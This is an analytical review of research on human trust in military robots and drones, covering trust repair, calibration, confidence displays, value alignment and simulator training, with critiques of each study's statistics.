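Trust repair is anything a robot or its designers do to restore trust after it has fallen. The robot might apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better, or perform well again. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, summarise a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, who found mixed results for the verbal methods. Apologies tend to work better soon after the failure. Explanations work less well after severe failures. This fits the failed missions in the river experiment, although there the robot gave its explanation beforehand. Researchers have mostly tested promises together with apologies or explanations, and the separate effect of promises is inconsistent. No method has proved better than the rest.

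"Better" in these comparisons usually means that trust rose more. Calibration depends on whether the method gives the operator any information about future performance.

An apology gives the operator very little information. If a UGV apologises for driving into a ditch, he learns that it detected the error, which is of some use, but not whether it will drive into the next ditch. If the apology restores his trust while the steering remains as bad as before, he is less safe than he was without it.

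An explanation can help more when it names a cause the operator can look out for. If he is told that low sun blinded the camera, he can keep trusting the vehicle at midday and watch it more closely at dusk, which would make his trust more specific. But the explanation has to be true, and people may accept a false one until events prove it wrong, as the dried-up river showed.

Of these methods, only renewed performance gives direct evidence about reliability. It is slow, and operators may draw conclusions from too few successes, as the *Minecraft* operators perhaps did. It also requires the operator to keep using the vehicle, or at least to watch it work.

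Trust dampening, the opposite of trust repair, lowers trust that has risen too high. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues listed several possible methods in 2020, and Webb and Hunt give the example of a timely warning that a task may be too difficult for the robot. A warning has to be specific to improve calibration. "This vehicle may make mistakes" would lower trust on good roads, where trust is warranted, as well as in rubble. The written message in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiments was more useful because it appeared only after people had repeatedly made the worse choice, though it may have changed only their behavior and not their trust.

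Dampening also gets less attention than repair, according to Webb and Hunt. A plausible reason is that over-trust is harder to spot. An operator who has lost trust complains or takes the controls, but one who trusts the vehicle too much leaves it alone, just as an operator whose trust is about right would.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt think researchers focus too much on repairing trust. They propose "trust satisficing", keeping trust at a level that is good enough for the task. The amount of trust a task requires can change even when the operator's opinion of the robot does not. An operator needs little trust to send a slow rover to map an empty building, but would need far more to fly an unreliable drone near civilians, perhaps more than anyone should place in a robot.

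A team that lacks the necessary trust can try to raise it, or can reduce the amount it needs by giving a person more control. If a squad leader doesn't trust his UGV to pass through a crowd, he can drive it through himself and hand control back on the other side.

That is an attractive feature of the proposal, but sufficient trust and calibrated trust are different goals. The four cases in the table are invented, and they rest on the generous assumption that one seven-point scale can measure the operator's trust, the trust the vehicle warrants and the trust the task requires.

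| Operator's trust | Trust the vehicle deserves | Trust the task needs | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Raise the operator's trust |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Give the operator more control |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Lower his trust and give him more control |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Nothing for this task, though he under-trusts the vehicle |

In the second case, an apology or a reassuring explanation could bring trust up to 6 and let the mission continue, but the operator would then trust the vehicle too much. In the third, trust is already sufficient, so a system that checked only for sufficiency would do nothing. Webb and Hunt do include dampening for robots whose abilities no longer suit the task. But to use it, the system would need a good estimate of what the robot can do, not just of what the operator thinks of it.

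They envisage a team that, before a mission, answers a short trust questionnaire, learns how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agrees on when a person should take over. During the mission, each robot would keep estimating how far it can trust its teammates and how far they trust it. It would base the second estimate on signs such as fewer delegated tasks, closer monitoring, more overrides or a person keeping their distance. If that estimate fell too low, the robot might try to repair trust or hand over some control. Afterwards, the team would review the records and ask whether a different response would have worked better.

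The chapter outlines this framework but reports no test of it as a whole. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment on one component, in which 22 people each worked with two rovers in a space of about 200 square metres while a tracking system recorded everyone's movements. Changes in people's trust correlated with how closely they moved in step with the rover they used most. In one condition the experimenters deliberately interrupted communications with the robots, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

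A correlation among 22 people is far from enough evidence that a robot could tell from a soldier's walk that he has stopped trusting it. He may be out of step because he is tired or under fire. Overrides and closer monitoring also have causes other than distrust.

An operator may also have good reason to override the UGV. If dust has obscured its camera, for example, the squad leader is right to take the controls. A system that classified the override as a sign of damaged trust might respond with an explanation designed to restore that trust, even though his doubts were justified. A fair test of the framework would therefore include failures that ought to lower trust, and would check whether the system refrains from trying to restore it in those cases.

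## Trust, confidence and the decision to follow the robot

In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, operators generally used the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise took manual control. A soldier with a UGV often faces a narrower choice, whether to accept or overrule the vehicle's threat report or recommended action. The comparison between trust and self-confidence still applies, but his self-confidence then concerns a single judgement, such as whether the doorway he has just looked at is clear.

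### Same trust, different decisions

Suppose two squad leaders, Baker and Cole, both believe that their UGV's reports are right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a threat. The vehicle reports a gunman behind a doorway. Before the report, Baker, who saw the doorway through dust, was 60% sure it was clear, and Cole, who had a clean view, was 90% sure.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance of a gunman that each of them should now believe. For Baker, a gunman has a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a clear doorway has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the chance of a gunman is 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%. For Cole, the weights are 0.08 and 0.18, so the chance is about 31%. If they only want to be right, Baker should accept the report and Cole should reject it, although they would give the vehicle the same trust rating.

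An operator who thinks his own answer is right with probability *c* and the robot's is right with probability *a* should switch to the robot's answer when (1 − *c*) × *a* > *c* × (1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* > *c*. Lee and Moray's operators therefore behaved much as a rational person would.

The simple rule assumes that man and machine make their mistakes independently, which fails if the same dust blinds both of them. It also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If walking into a gunman is more than 2.25 times as bad as stopping for nothing, Cole should stop his men even though he thinks the report is probably wrong. An observer would count this as trust.

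Trust can also change without affecting any decisions. In the example, if both men's trust rose from 80% to 85%, Baker would still accept the report, and Cole would still reject it if he only wanted to be right. Only someone between 80% and 85% sure of his own judgement would decide differently.

### Checking the robot's report against the street

What operators could see for themselves had a large effect in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, an experiment by Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022). Each of 118 students played a soldier who travels a convoy's route with a robot and looks for terrorist threats. The students stopped at 24 simulated urban scenes. About 20 seconds into each stop, the robot, which they never saw, sent a message that called the scene safe or threatening and gave a reason.

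The robot gave half the students physical reasons, such as a heat reading that suggested a fire or an X-ray image of a weapon, and gave the rest psychological reasons, such as facial temperatures that suggested stress. Both groups saw the same scenes. Lin and colleagues expected physical reasons to make people think of the robot as an advanced tool and psychological ones to make them think of it as a teammate. They predicted that students would trust the robot more if it gave physical reasons.

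The scenes also varied in how dangerous they looked. The safest-looking scenes had new buildings, one suspicious object and a few angry faces. The most dangerous had boarded or broken windows, more suspicious objects, and people who seemed ready to riot. After each message, the students rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation.

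Ratings were about 4 when the robot's verdict matched the look of the scene and about 2.5 when it did not. The kind of reason made no overall difference. The one exception was a quiet scene near a bus stop that the robot called a threat. The students trusted this verdict more when an X-ray had shown a weapon than when the robot had detected agitated speech, which they couldn't hear. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the details of this single scene may explain the difference.

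The rating of 2.5 depends on only two scenes with clear mismatches. The robot called one of the eight safest-looking scenes a threat and one of the eight most dangerous-looking scenes safe. Lin and colleagues kept such mismatches rare because they thought more would quickly undermine trust in the robot.

Doubting a report that conflicts with the scene is reasonable, for the same reason that Cole was right to doubt his UGV. However, the students never learnt how often the robot was right, so nobody can say whether they doubted it by the right amount. Their doubt could also be a problem in practice, because a robot with an X-ray camera is most useful when it detects something the soldier can't see, which is when these students trusted it least.

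### Who trusted the robot more

Before the simulation, the students filled in questionnaires about automation and robots. The table shows how strongly some of the scales correlated with their average trust in the simulated robot.

| What the scale measures | Robot gave physical reasons | Robot gave psychological reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to rely on a robot partner | .07 | .44 |
| Confidence in security robots that analyse people | −.10 | .42 |
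| Confidence in security robots that analyse physical evidence | .11 | .45 |
| All-or-none beliefs about automation | −.41 | −.14 |
| Dislike of interacting with robots | −.21 | −.38 |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a fifth of the differences between people. The correlations in the top three rows differed reliably between the two groups, but those in the bottom two did not. The difference for intention to rely on a robot was no longer reliable when Lin and colleagues analysed several scales together.

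They interpret the results as evidence that people who already think of robots as teammates trust a robot more when it makes human-like judgements. The third row fits this poorly. Confidence in robots that analyse physical evidence should have predicted trust in the robot that did so, but it predicted trust only in the other robot. Perhaps people rely on their general opinion of robots when they can't judge a robot's method, and find it harder to judge a claim about someone's state of mind than an X-ray of a gun.

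The two scales about security robots also resemble the outcome they predict. On both, respondents rate how confident they would be in a robot in written scenarios, and in the simulation the students answered nearly the same question about a robot on a screen. The students felt more anxious in the dangerous-looking scenes, but their anxiety had almost no relationship with how much they trusted the robot.

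The students' confidence in the robot and their willingness to act on its advice were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = .94). Both were ratings on the same screen, and the students never had to send anyone down a street because the robot had called it safe, so the correlation does not prove that trust leads to action.

### A robot that reports its own confidence

The robot could help the operator compare his confidence with its accuracy by reporting its own confidence level. In Baker's case, "gunman, 55% confident" should leave him undecided, while "gunman, 95% confident" should convince him, provided that the percentages match how often the robot is right.

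*How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022) reports an experiment with 66 volunteers from a university. Each participant directed a robot through a collapsed building in the online game platform *Roblox* and decided what help each victim needed: none, a first-aid kit, a medical team or evacuation. The robot, which a hidden experimenter controlled, scanned the victims and recommended one of the four options. Participants knew from their training that its recommendations were right 70% of the time. When a recommendation was wrong, they could notice the error from a cue in the surroundings, such as fire or dust.

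Each participant completed two missions, with up to 20 victims in each, and saw the robot's confidence in only one mission. The table shows average trust, on a seven-point scale, and reliance, the share of recommendations that participants followed.

| | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, confidence shown | 5.34 | .724 |
| Mission 1, confidence not shown | 5.20 | .701 |
| Mission 2, confidence shown | 5.14 | .715 |
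| Mission 2, confidence not shown | 5.09 | .697 |

Neither trust nor reliance changed reliably. Wolff writes in the abstract that trust was higher when the robot gave its confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .121). The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the test covered only about 50 of the 66 participants.

In an unplanned analysis, the effect of confidence information on trust depended on the format of the robot's messages. Among people who received graphics, average trust was 5.55 with the confidence information and 4.80 without it. Among those who received text, it was 4.82 with the information and 5.56 without it. Wolff concludes that graphical confidence information improved trust. By the same reasoning, written confidence information reduced trust by about as much. Because the analysis was unplanned and each group had only about 22 people, both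 results need to be replicated before a designer acts on them.

The robot's stated confidence averaged 70% over the mission, which matched its record, but Wolff randomised it for each victim. A recommendation with high confidence was therefore no more likely to be right than one with low confidence. In both versions of the invented example below, the robot gives 20 recommendations with an average confidence of 70%, and 14 of the recommendations are right.

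| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right, if the confidence is informative | Right, if the confidence is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 7 |

An operator who has time to check only ten recommendations should check the ones with 50% confidence. He then lets one error through if the confidence values are informative and three if they are random, which is also the average if he picks the ten at random. Wolff's participants could gain nothing by using the values they saw, so an increase in trust would have been unjustified, and their unchanged reliance is not evidence against displays that show informative values.

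Wolff also concludes that reliance was well calibrated, because people followed about 70% of the recommendations of a robot that was right 70% of the time. Similar rates don't establish good calibration, since a participant could follow 14 of 20 recommendations and still accept all six wrong ones.

The effect of an aid's stated confidence also depends on its expertise. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 people an imperfect target-detection aid, varying its confidence and whether it was an expert or a novice. When its confidence was high, people were more willing to comply with the expert aid than with the novice one. This makes sense, since a novice may be wrong about how good it is.

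### When soldier and adviser have different priorities

Two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do if one is in more of a hurry. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people trust an adviser more when it shares their priorities.

University of Michigan students played a soldier searching 40 sites in a town. At each site, a drone scanned the building and reported the chance of an armed threat. Software then recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or entering without it. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. Students who entered without it lost five points of health if a gunman was inside. After each site, students saw how their choice turned out and rated their trust in the recommendations from 0 to 100.

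The software scored each choice by a weighted sum of its costs:

R = −(w_health × health lost) − (w_time × time lost)

The two weights add up to 1. If being shot is a loss of ten units and waiting for the robot is a loss of two, a cautious student with a health weight of 0.8 should send the robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 5%, because 0.8 × 10 × 0.05 equals 0.2 × 2. An adviser with a health weight of 0.2 would send it only when the chance is above 80%. When the chance is between 5% and 80%, the adviser would recommend going in without the robot, and the student would find that advice reckless even if the drone's scan were perfect.

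Each student worked with three versions of the adviser, one per mission. The first had fixed priorities and assumed that the student shared them. The second estimated the student's priorities but still based its advice on its own. The third adopted the priorities it had estimated. The software estimated these priorities from the student's choices. For example, a student who sent the robot in despite a low chance of a threat probably put health first.

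Bhat and Shi ran the experiment twice. For the first 30 students, the software started with a good estimate of their priorities, based on data from earlier students, most of whom cared more about health than time. For another 24, it started by treating every balance of health and time as equally likely.

| | Fixed priorities | Estimated the student's but kept its own | Adopted the student's |
|---|---|---|---|
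| Good first guess: average trust | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Good first guess: advice followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| No first guess: average trust | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| No first guess: advice followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

Matching the software's priorities to the students' raised trust and agreement a great deal when the software started with no estimate of those priorities, but not at all when it started with a good one. Bhat and Shi reason that a good initial estimate leaves little to adjust. The paper does not report the fixed priorities of the adviser that never learnt, but trust in that adviser was 73 in one experiment and 42 in the other, so its priorities were probably much further from the students' in the second. If so, the benefit of matching was measured against an adviser that suited hardly any of them.

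Agreement can rise for two reasons when priorities match. The student may trust the adviser more, or the adviser may simply recommend what the student was going to do anyway. The software's own model of its users separates these. It assumes that someone with trust *t* (from 0 to 1) follows the advice with probability

*t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

where *q* is the chance that he would have chosen the same action by himself. With no first guess and fixed priorities, trust was 0.42 and students followed 70% of the advice, which makes *q* about 0.5. With matched priorities, trust was 0.65 and they followed 89%, which makes *q* about 0.7. Either change alone would have raised agreement only to about 82%. The calculation is rough, because it uses averages and treats a mark on a slider as a probability, but it suggests that a good part of the extra agreement was not due to trust.

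The students also felt they performed better with the matched adviser and found it less frustrating. Their actual scores, which combined remaining health and time according to each student's own priorities, averaged 51.6 with the matched adviser and 45.9 with the fixed one. This difference could be due to chance, but with only 24 people and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a modest real improvement.

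Whether the extra trust was justified depends on whose priorities should count. An adviser that shares a soldier's priorities is more useful to him, but his commander may disagree if the soldier is so cautious that he sends the armoured robot into every building and keeps the rest of the platoon waiting.

### Three experiments with aircraft

The rescue robot and the armoured robot moved on the ground, and the robot in the threat-assessment study travelled a convoy route. The next three experiments simulated unmanned aircraft. Participants judged targets on a screen, as a UGV operator also does, but did nothing comparable to getting a vehicle across rubble.

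*Trust in automated systems the effect of automation level on trust calibration* (Walliser, 2011), from the Naval Postgraduate School, reports an experiment in which 30 people controlled the video feed from a simulated aircraft and identified friendly and enemy personnel on the ground. They had an automated identification system, which worked at one of three levels of automation and with varying accuracy. Their trust was better calibrated under "management by consent", in which the system proposes an action and waits for the person to approve it, and when the system was less accurate.

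Needing to approve each proposal may have made people look at it more carefully. A less accurate system gives its users more errors to learn from, which may explain the other result. Neither is a reason to prefer a worse system, since someone can be perfectly calibrated to a poor aid and still miss many targets. The comparison between levels of automation is also tentative, because there were only ten people at each level.

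Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 trained Army operators in the simulator the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle aircraft. In a one-hour mission, they searched a busy civilian area for an important target. A new identification system also alerted them to armoured personnel carriers, and they had to check whether each one was really there. The alerts were right 90% of the time for half of the operators and 70% of the time for the other half.

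The difference in accuracy did not produce a difference on either of two trust questionnaires, one of which was the Jian scale. (The Jian result is reported as *t* = 3.0 with p = .77, which are inconsistent, and the t value should probably be 0.30.) The two groups did differ on two individual statements, one about whether the system analysed problems consistently and the other "When I am uncertain about a decision, I believe the system rather than myself."

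The second statement may be more sensitive than a general trust questionnaire because it involves the comparison that Lee and Moray thought decisive, while a general questionnaire covers only the system. But Wilson and colleagues used a lenient one-tailed test, and among all the statements in two questionnaires, one or two could easily show a difference by chance.

They also report that accuracy affected trust more among tired operators. The gap in trust between the two accuracy groups was 5.0 points among the most tired operators and 0.4 among the least tired. Dividing 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in an average cell, so one or two unusual operators could have produced this pattern. Everyone took part in the evening after a duty day of more than 12 hours, so the study had no properly rested operators for comparison.

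Wilson and colleagues recorded how often the operators used the system's suggestions but report no results. Their study, the only one of these experiments with trained military operators, therefore can't show whether the operators who trusted the system more also used it more.

Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, directly examined changed decisions. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as friend or foe, then decided whether to attack individual targets with a simulated drone strike. After their first choice, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The Houston Herald reports 135 participants in one experiment and 423 in another.

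The robot's advice was random. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI for life and death decisions* reports that two-thirds of participants let the AI influence their decisions, although they knew it was fallible. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that about 70% of first choices were right, but only about 50% of final ones.

The 50% accuracy probably does not cover every decision. If random advice contradicts people half the time, and two-thirds of them follow it whenever it does, accuracy falls from 70% to about 57%. A figure of 50% makes more sense if it covers only the decisions on which the robot disagreed, or if the robot disagreed more than half the time. Either way, people who were right 70% of the time were replacing their own answers with random ones.

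The robot's appearance mattered little. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a physically present robot and one on a screen, and only a modest effect of making a virtual robot more human-like.

They call this overtrust, and in one sense it was, because the advice deserved no weight. But a reversal alone doesn't show whether someone thought highly of the robot or poorly of his own memory. The participants had seen the images only briefly, and according to UC Merced, nobody told them whether their final choices were correct. A person who felt 50% sure of his answer would expect to do no worse by switching to the answer of a robot he trusted only slightly more than a guess. In that case, showing him how good his own first choices were might be the remedy.

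A switch from sparing a target to attacking it is much stronger evidence of misplaced trust than a switch the other way. Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them not to kill innocent people. Someone who holds fire because the robot labels the target a friend may therefore be taking the safer option, as Cole would if he stopped his men.

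### When a trust rating predicts the decision

Trust and behaviour moved together most clearly in the second Michigan experiment. Students rated the adviser right after each decision and its result, they based their decisions only on the advice and their own judgement, and the gap in trust was more than 20 points. In Hartzler and colleagues' drone experiment, which shared some of these features, people accepted more flight plans unread when their latest trust rating was high.

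Even in the Michigan study, Bhat and Shi show only that students on average trusted the matched adviser more and followed it more often, not that the students who trusted it most also followed it most. A commander would need evidence of that individual-level link to use trust ratings to identify soldiers likely to misuse a UGV. Porter and Fealing looked for the link with TOAST and found no correlation.

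Small differences in trust are unlikely to predict decisions, because few people's trust in the robot is nearly equal to their confidence in themselves. Trust in Wolff's missions with and without stated confidence differed by only about a tenth of a point, which would have changed few decisions, if any. Trust ratings also predict decisions poorly when the operator can see for himself whether the robot is right. A soldier who trusts his UGV completely should still reject its report that a doorway is clear if he can see a rifle in it.

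Asking people whether they would rely on a robot is not a safe substitute for recording whether they follow it. In the first Michigan experiment, students said they were less willing to rely on the matched adviser than on the fixed one (3.7 against 4.3 out of 7), though they had followed both equally often and trusted them about equally. Bhat and Shi suggest that the matched adviser's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

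Holbrook and colleagues recorded people's choices before the robot gave its opinion, so they could distinguish following the robot from agreeing with it by coincidence. Most of the other methods cannot do this. In Wolff's experiment and in Michigan, a person who ignored the robot completely would still have agreed with it some of the time. For a UGV, a researcher could ask the squad leader whether the doorway is clear and how sure he is, show him the vehicle's report, and then ask both questions again. If he had also rated his trust in the vehicle beforehand, his answers would show whether he switches when his trust exceeds his confidence, and whether he feels surer after a wrong report. But the procedure might change what it measures, because a squad leader who has just committed himself to an answer may defend it, and so rely on the vehicle less than he would if nobody had asked.

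## What soldiers bring with them and what training in a simulator changes

Most of the experiments so far used students who first encountered the robot on the day of the experiment. A soldier who receives a UGV may already have an opinion of such machines and may have trained on a simulated one. Both could affect how much he trusts the vehicle on its first mission, before he has seen enough of its performance to judge it.

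### Opinions before any contact

In early 2019, more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered a survey on how willing they would be to deploy in a combat team with a robot at each of four levels of independence (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

If a person controlled every function, 3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. The share was 6% for a robot that carried out some pre-programmed functions under human control, about 32% for one that could use force according to pre-programmed rules in set areas, and about 47% for one that could decide to use force by itself.

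Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority of cadets would be unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons, but the share in their figures is 47% when weighted by the size of each service (42% in the navy, 48% in the army and 50% in the air force). It becomes a majority only if cadets who were unsure are also counted, and they may be much easier to win over.

Willingness to deploy is also different from trust. A cadet may oppose an armed robot because he thinks no machine should decide to kill, even if he expects it to hit whatever it aims at, or he may have no moral objection but fear that it will shoot his own side. Practical worries were common, with 86% of cadets calling targeting accuracy an important risk and 83% safety, while 59% named accountability. But these ratings measure how much a risk matters to the cadets, not how likely they think it is.

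The word "robot" may by itself have put some cadets off. Twenty-seven were reluctant to deploy even with a machine that a person controlled completely, although Australian forces already use remotely controlled gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with those turrets.

Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) write in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* that cadets' opinions matter because theirs will be the first generation to use autonomous systems systematically. Galliott and Wyatt add that a lieutenant who distrusts a robot will probably pass his distrust on to his soldiers, who may then leave the robot behind. They recommend including such machines in officer training. That may be good advice, but they surveyed the cadets only once and did not follow them into training. The survey therefore cannot show whether practice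 would make cadets more willing to use the machines, and practice with a robot that aimed badly ought to make them less willing.

### Four groups from 19 people

People also differ in temperament, and some may trust any machine more readily than others do. Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues looked for these types of people at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory in *Analysis of Facial Expressions* (2020). They used a convoy simulation. *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations* (Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2016) had described its methods.

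Each driver sat in a simulator on a moving platform and followed another vehicle round a two-lane circuit. The driver had to stay in lane, keep the right distance, and press buttons to classify pedestrians. There were five drives of about 12 minutes each, one without automation. On the other four, the automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and worked either well or badly. Drivers could switch it on and off as they liked.

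Neubauer and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 65 but had complete data from only 19. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* calls them soldiers, but the Army's own report does not. A statistical program found four groups among them based on age, personality, reactions to uncertainty, and initial ratings of trust, stress and workload.

| People | Who they were | How their trust changed | Neubauer and colleagues' verdict |
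|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The oldest; outgoing and keen on change | Higher with good automation, with a milder reaction to bad | Prone to over-trust |
| 6 | Average on most scales, but anxious about uncertainty | Fell sharply when bad automation had full control | Under-trust |
| 3 | Agreeable, not very conscientious | Higher with good automation, lower when bad automation had full control | Best calibrated |
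| 4 | The youngest and most neurotic | Fell with bad automation | Biased against automation |

Three people are too few to establish that a well-calibrated type of driver exists. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers used initial trust to help assign people to groups and then compared the groups on how far their trust moved from its initial level. Someone who starts near the top of a scale has little room to rise, so groups formed this way could differ even if temperament had no effect on how people respond to automation.

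The personality descriptions are also questionable. The group of three scored lowest on the "cognitive uncertainty" scale and the group of four scored highest, yet Neubauer and colleagues take both results as signs that people preferred predictability.

They also base the verdicts partly on facial expressions, which software analysed from webcam recordings. The six people in the first row showed more anger and fear when they drove themselves than when the automation drove, and Neubauer and colleagues count this as evidence of over-trust. But those people may have found driving more stressful than being driven. To show over-trust, the researchers would need evidence that these drivers left the automation on when they should have taken over.

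The most solid result is that, across all 19 drivers, trust rose from its initial level with good automation and fell with bad automation on both questionnaires (p = .002 and p = .008). It is less clear whether the four groups reacted differently to reliability, since the difference was significant on one questionnaire (p = .013) but not on the Jian scale (p = .064).

In the Army Research Laboratory's *Personality-based approach may be key to partnering with robots* (2020), Neubauer says that people prone to over-trust are more likely to need encouragement to take over, and that the same encouragement might harm people already biased against automation. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't include any such encouragement. A commander shouldn't sort soldiers into these four types based on this evidence.

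### Novices, experienced soldiers and a gun in another room

Ortiz, Fiorella and colleagues (2010), in *Teaming with a Robot*, ran a larger experiment comparing soldiers with different lengths of service. They tested 144 U.S. soldiers in 36 fire teams, each with a gunner and three riflemen. Half the soldiers were novices who had served an average of four months. The other half, from a different base, had served an average of 28 months.

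The teams fired modified weapons at targets on a large projection screen, in a desert scenario and an urban one. They first completed both scenarios with all four soldiers present and the gunner behind his machine gun. They then repeated them with the gunner in another room, where he used a camera to aim and fire a machine gun on a motorised mount. The soldiers filled in a questionnaire about their trust in unmanned systems before the experiment and after each urban mission.

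| Average trust score | Before | After the missions with everyone present | After the missions with the remote weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.64 | 21.03 | 21.50 |
| Experienced soldiers | 18.75 | 18.26 | 18.38 |

Novices' trust rose by 0.86 points from start to finish (p = .031), which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Experienced soldiers' trust fell by 0.37 points, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = .282).

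It is hard to say what the soldiers were trusting, because the weapon had no autonomy to judge. One statement they rated was about their confidence that the system's operator, who was their own gunner, would obey commands. Three-quarters of the answers came from riflemen, who worked beside the weapon but never controlled it, and Ortiz and colleagues do not report gunners' scores separately.

Nearly half of the novices' gain had appeared before their team used the remote weapon on a mission. The gunners had practised with it by then, but the riflemen had waited in another room. Perhaps the novices were growing comfortable with the simulator, with each other or with the questionnaire. Because every team used the remote weapon last, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their other main result, a rise in both groups'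 teamwork ratings when teams used the remote weapon. The two groups' ratings rose by almost the same amount (1.77 and 1.66 points), as one might expect if the gains came only from more practice as a team.

The change was significant among novices but not among experienced soldiers, which does not by itself prove that the groups differed. In a rough test using the published figures, the two groups' changes from start to finish differ by 1.23 points, which would be significant (p of about .02). But between the missions with everyone present and those with the remote weapon, novices gained 0.47 points and experienced soldiers 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p of about .2). So there is little evidence that novices reacted differently to the weapon.

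These tests also treat each soldier's answers as independent, although the 72 soldiers in each group came from only 18 teams of four. Teammates who have just had a good mission together will probably give similar answers. If the changes in teammates' scores correlated at even 0.1, the p-value for the novices' gain would rise above .05.

The groups differed in scenario difficulty as well as length of service. Ortiz and colleagues gave the experienced soldiers harder scenarios, in which targets were better hidden and visible for less time. If the remote weapon was less effective in those scenarios, the soldiers had less reason to trust it. But scenario difficulty can't explain why their trust was already lower before the first mission. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that experienced soldiers may have used unmanned systems before and so had settled opinions, but they report no data on which soldiers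 had used them.

They also report no scores for how well the teams shot. The novices may have been right to trust the weapon more, or they may have trusted a weapon that hit less often than their gunner did firing his own gun.

### Marines who thought they had trained the robot

At Camp Lejeune, Yurkovich and colleagues had Marines practice with a simulated robot before working with the real one. The researchers wanted to know whether Marines would trust a robot more if they believed they had trained it themselves.

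All 40 Marines played a video game in which they drove a copy of the robot through 38 short exercises. They moved it along hallways, searched and entered rooms, dealt with suspicious objects and crossed courtyards. Nineteen heard that the robot was learning from how they played, and a diagram of a neural network on their screen updated after every exercise. The other 21 played the same exercises just to learn what the robot could do. The researchers told them that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

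The robot learnt nothing in either case. While a Marine "trained" it, a researcher noted four of the Marine's habits: whether he drove fast or slowly, whether he inspected a box, whether he peered into rooms before entering, and whether he searched round the edge of an area or went straight to the door. When the researcher secretly drove the real robot later, he copied those habits. For the other group, he followed the same script every time.

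| | "Trained" the robot | Learned about an off-the-shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Trust after the live run (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Time spent in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds |

More of the Marines who "trained" the robot chose to let it act by itself, but the difference could be due to chance. The reported p of .167 is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test gives about .22. If the true rates were 63% and 43%, an experiment would need about 95 Marines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Marines chose before seeing the real robot move, so their choices show what they expected of it after the game.

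After the live run, Marines who had "trained" the robot trusted it slightly less than those who had not, the opposite of what Yurkovich and colleagues had predicted. With so few Marines, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.3, so there is no evidence that the pretended training helped, but a small benefit is still possible.

The number of glances was almost identical, but glances were an especially doubtful sign of trust here. Yurkovich and colleagues told the Marines that the robot would sound an alarm if it detected anything unusual, which gave them a reason to ignore its screen. The researchers also left four Marines out of a comparison of glance length because those men looked at only one of the two screens. Any of them who never looked at the robot's camera view may have trusted the robot more than anyone else did.

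### Did trust carry over from the game?

To find out whether trust transfers from a simulator to a real robot, researchers would have to measure it in both settings. Yurkovich and colleagues gave their questionnaire only once, after the live run. They compared two versions of the same game, with different stories about its purpose, but had no group that skipped the game, so nobody knows whether playing it raised trust, lowered it or made no difference.

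The Marines also learned very little about the robot's autonomy from the game. In both versions, they drove the simulated robot themselves, so they could learn how fast it moved and what its camera showed, but they never saw it make its own decisions.

Yurkovich and colleagues wanted to show Marines a playback of the robot's behaviour after the game, but lacked the resources. A playback would have tested their idea much better, because a Marine who had watched "his" robot enter five rooms could have formed an expectation and then checked it against the real robot. Without the playback, he had only the researchers' word that the robot had learnt from him.

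The two groups may also have seen similar behaviour in the live run. The scripted robot inspected the box and looked into the building before entering. A Marine who had done the same in the game would have seen his "trained" robot behave much like the scripted one, and the biggest difference may have been what the researchers told him about the robot.

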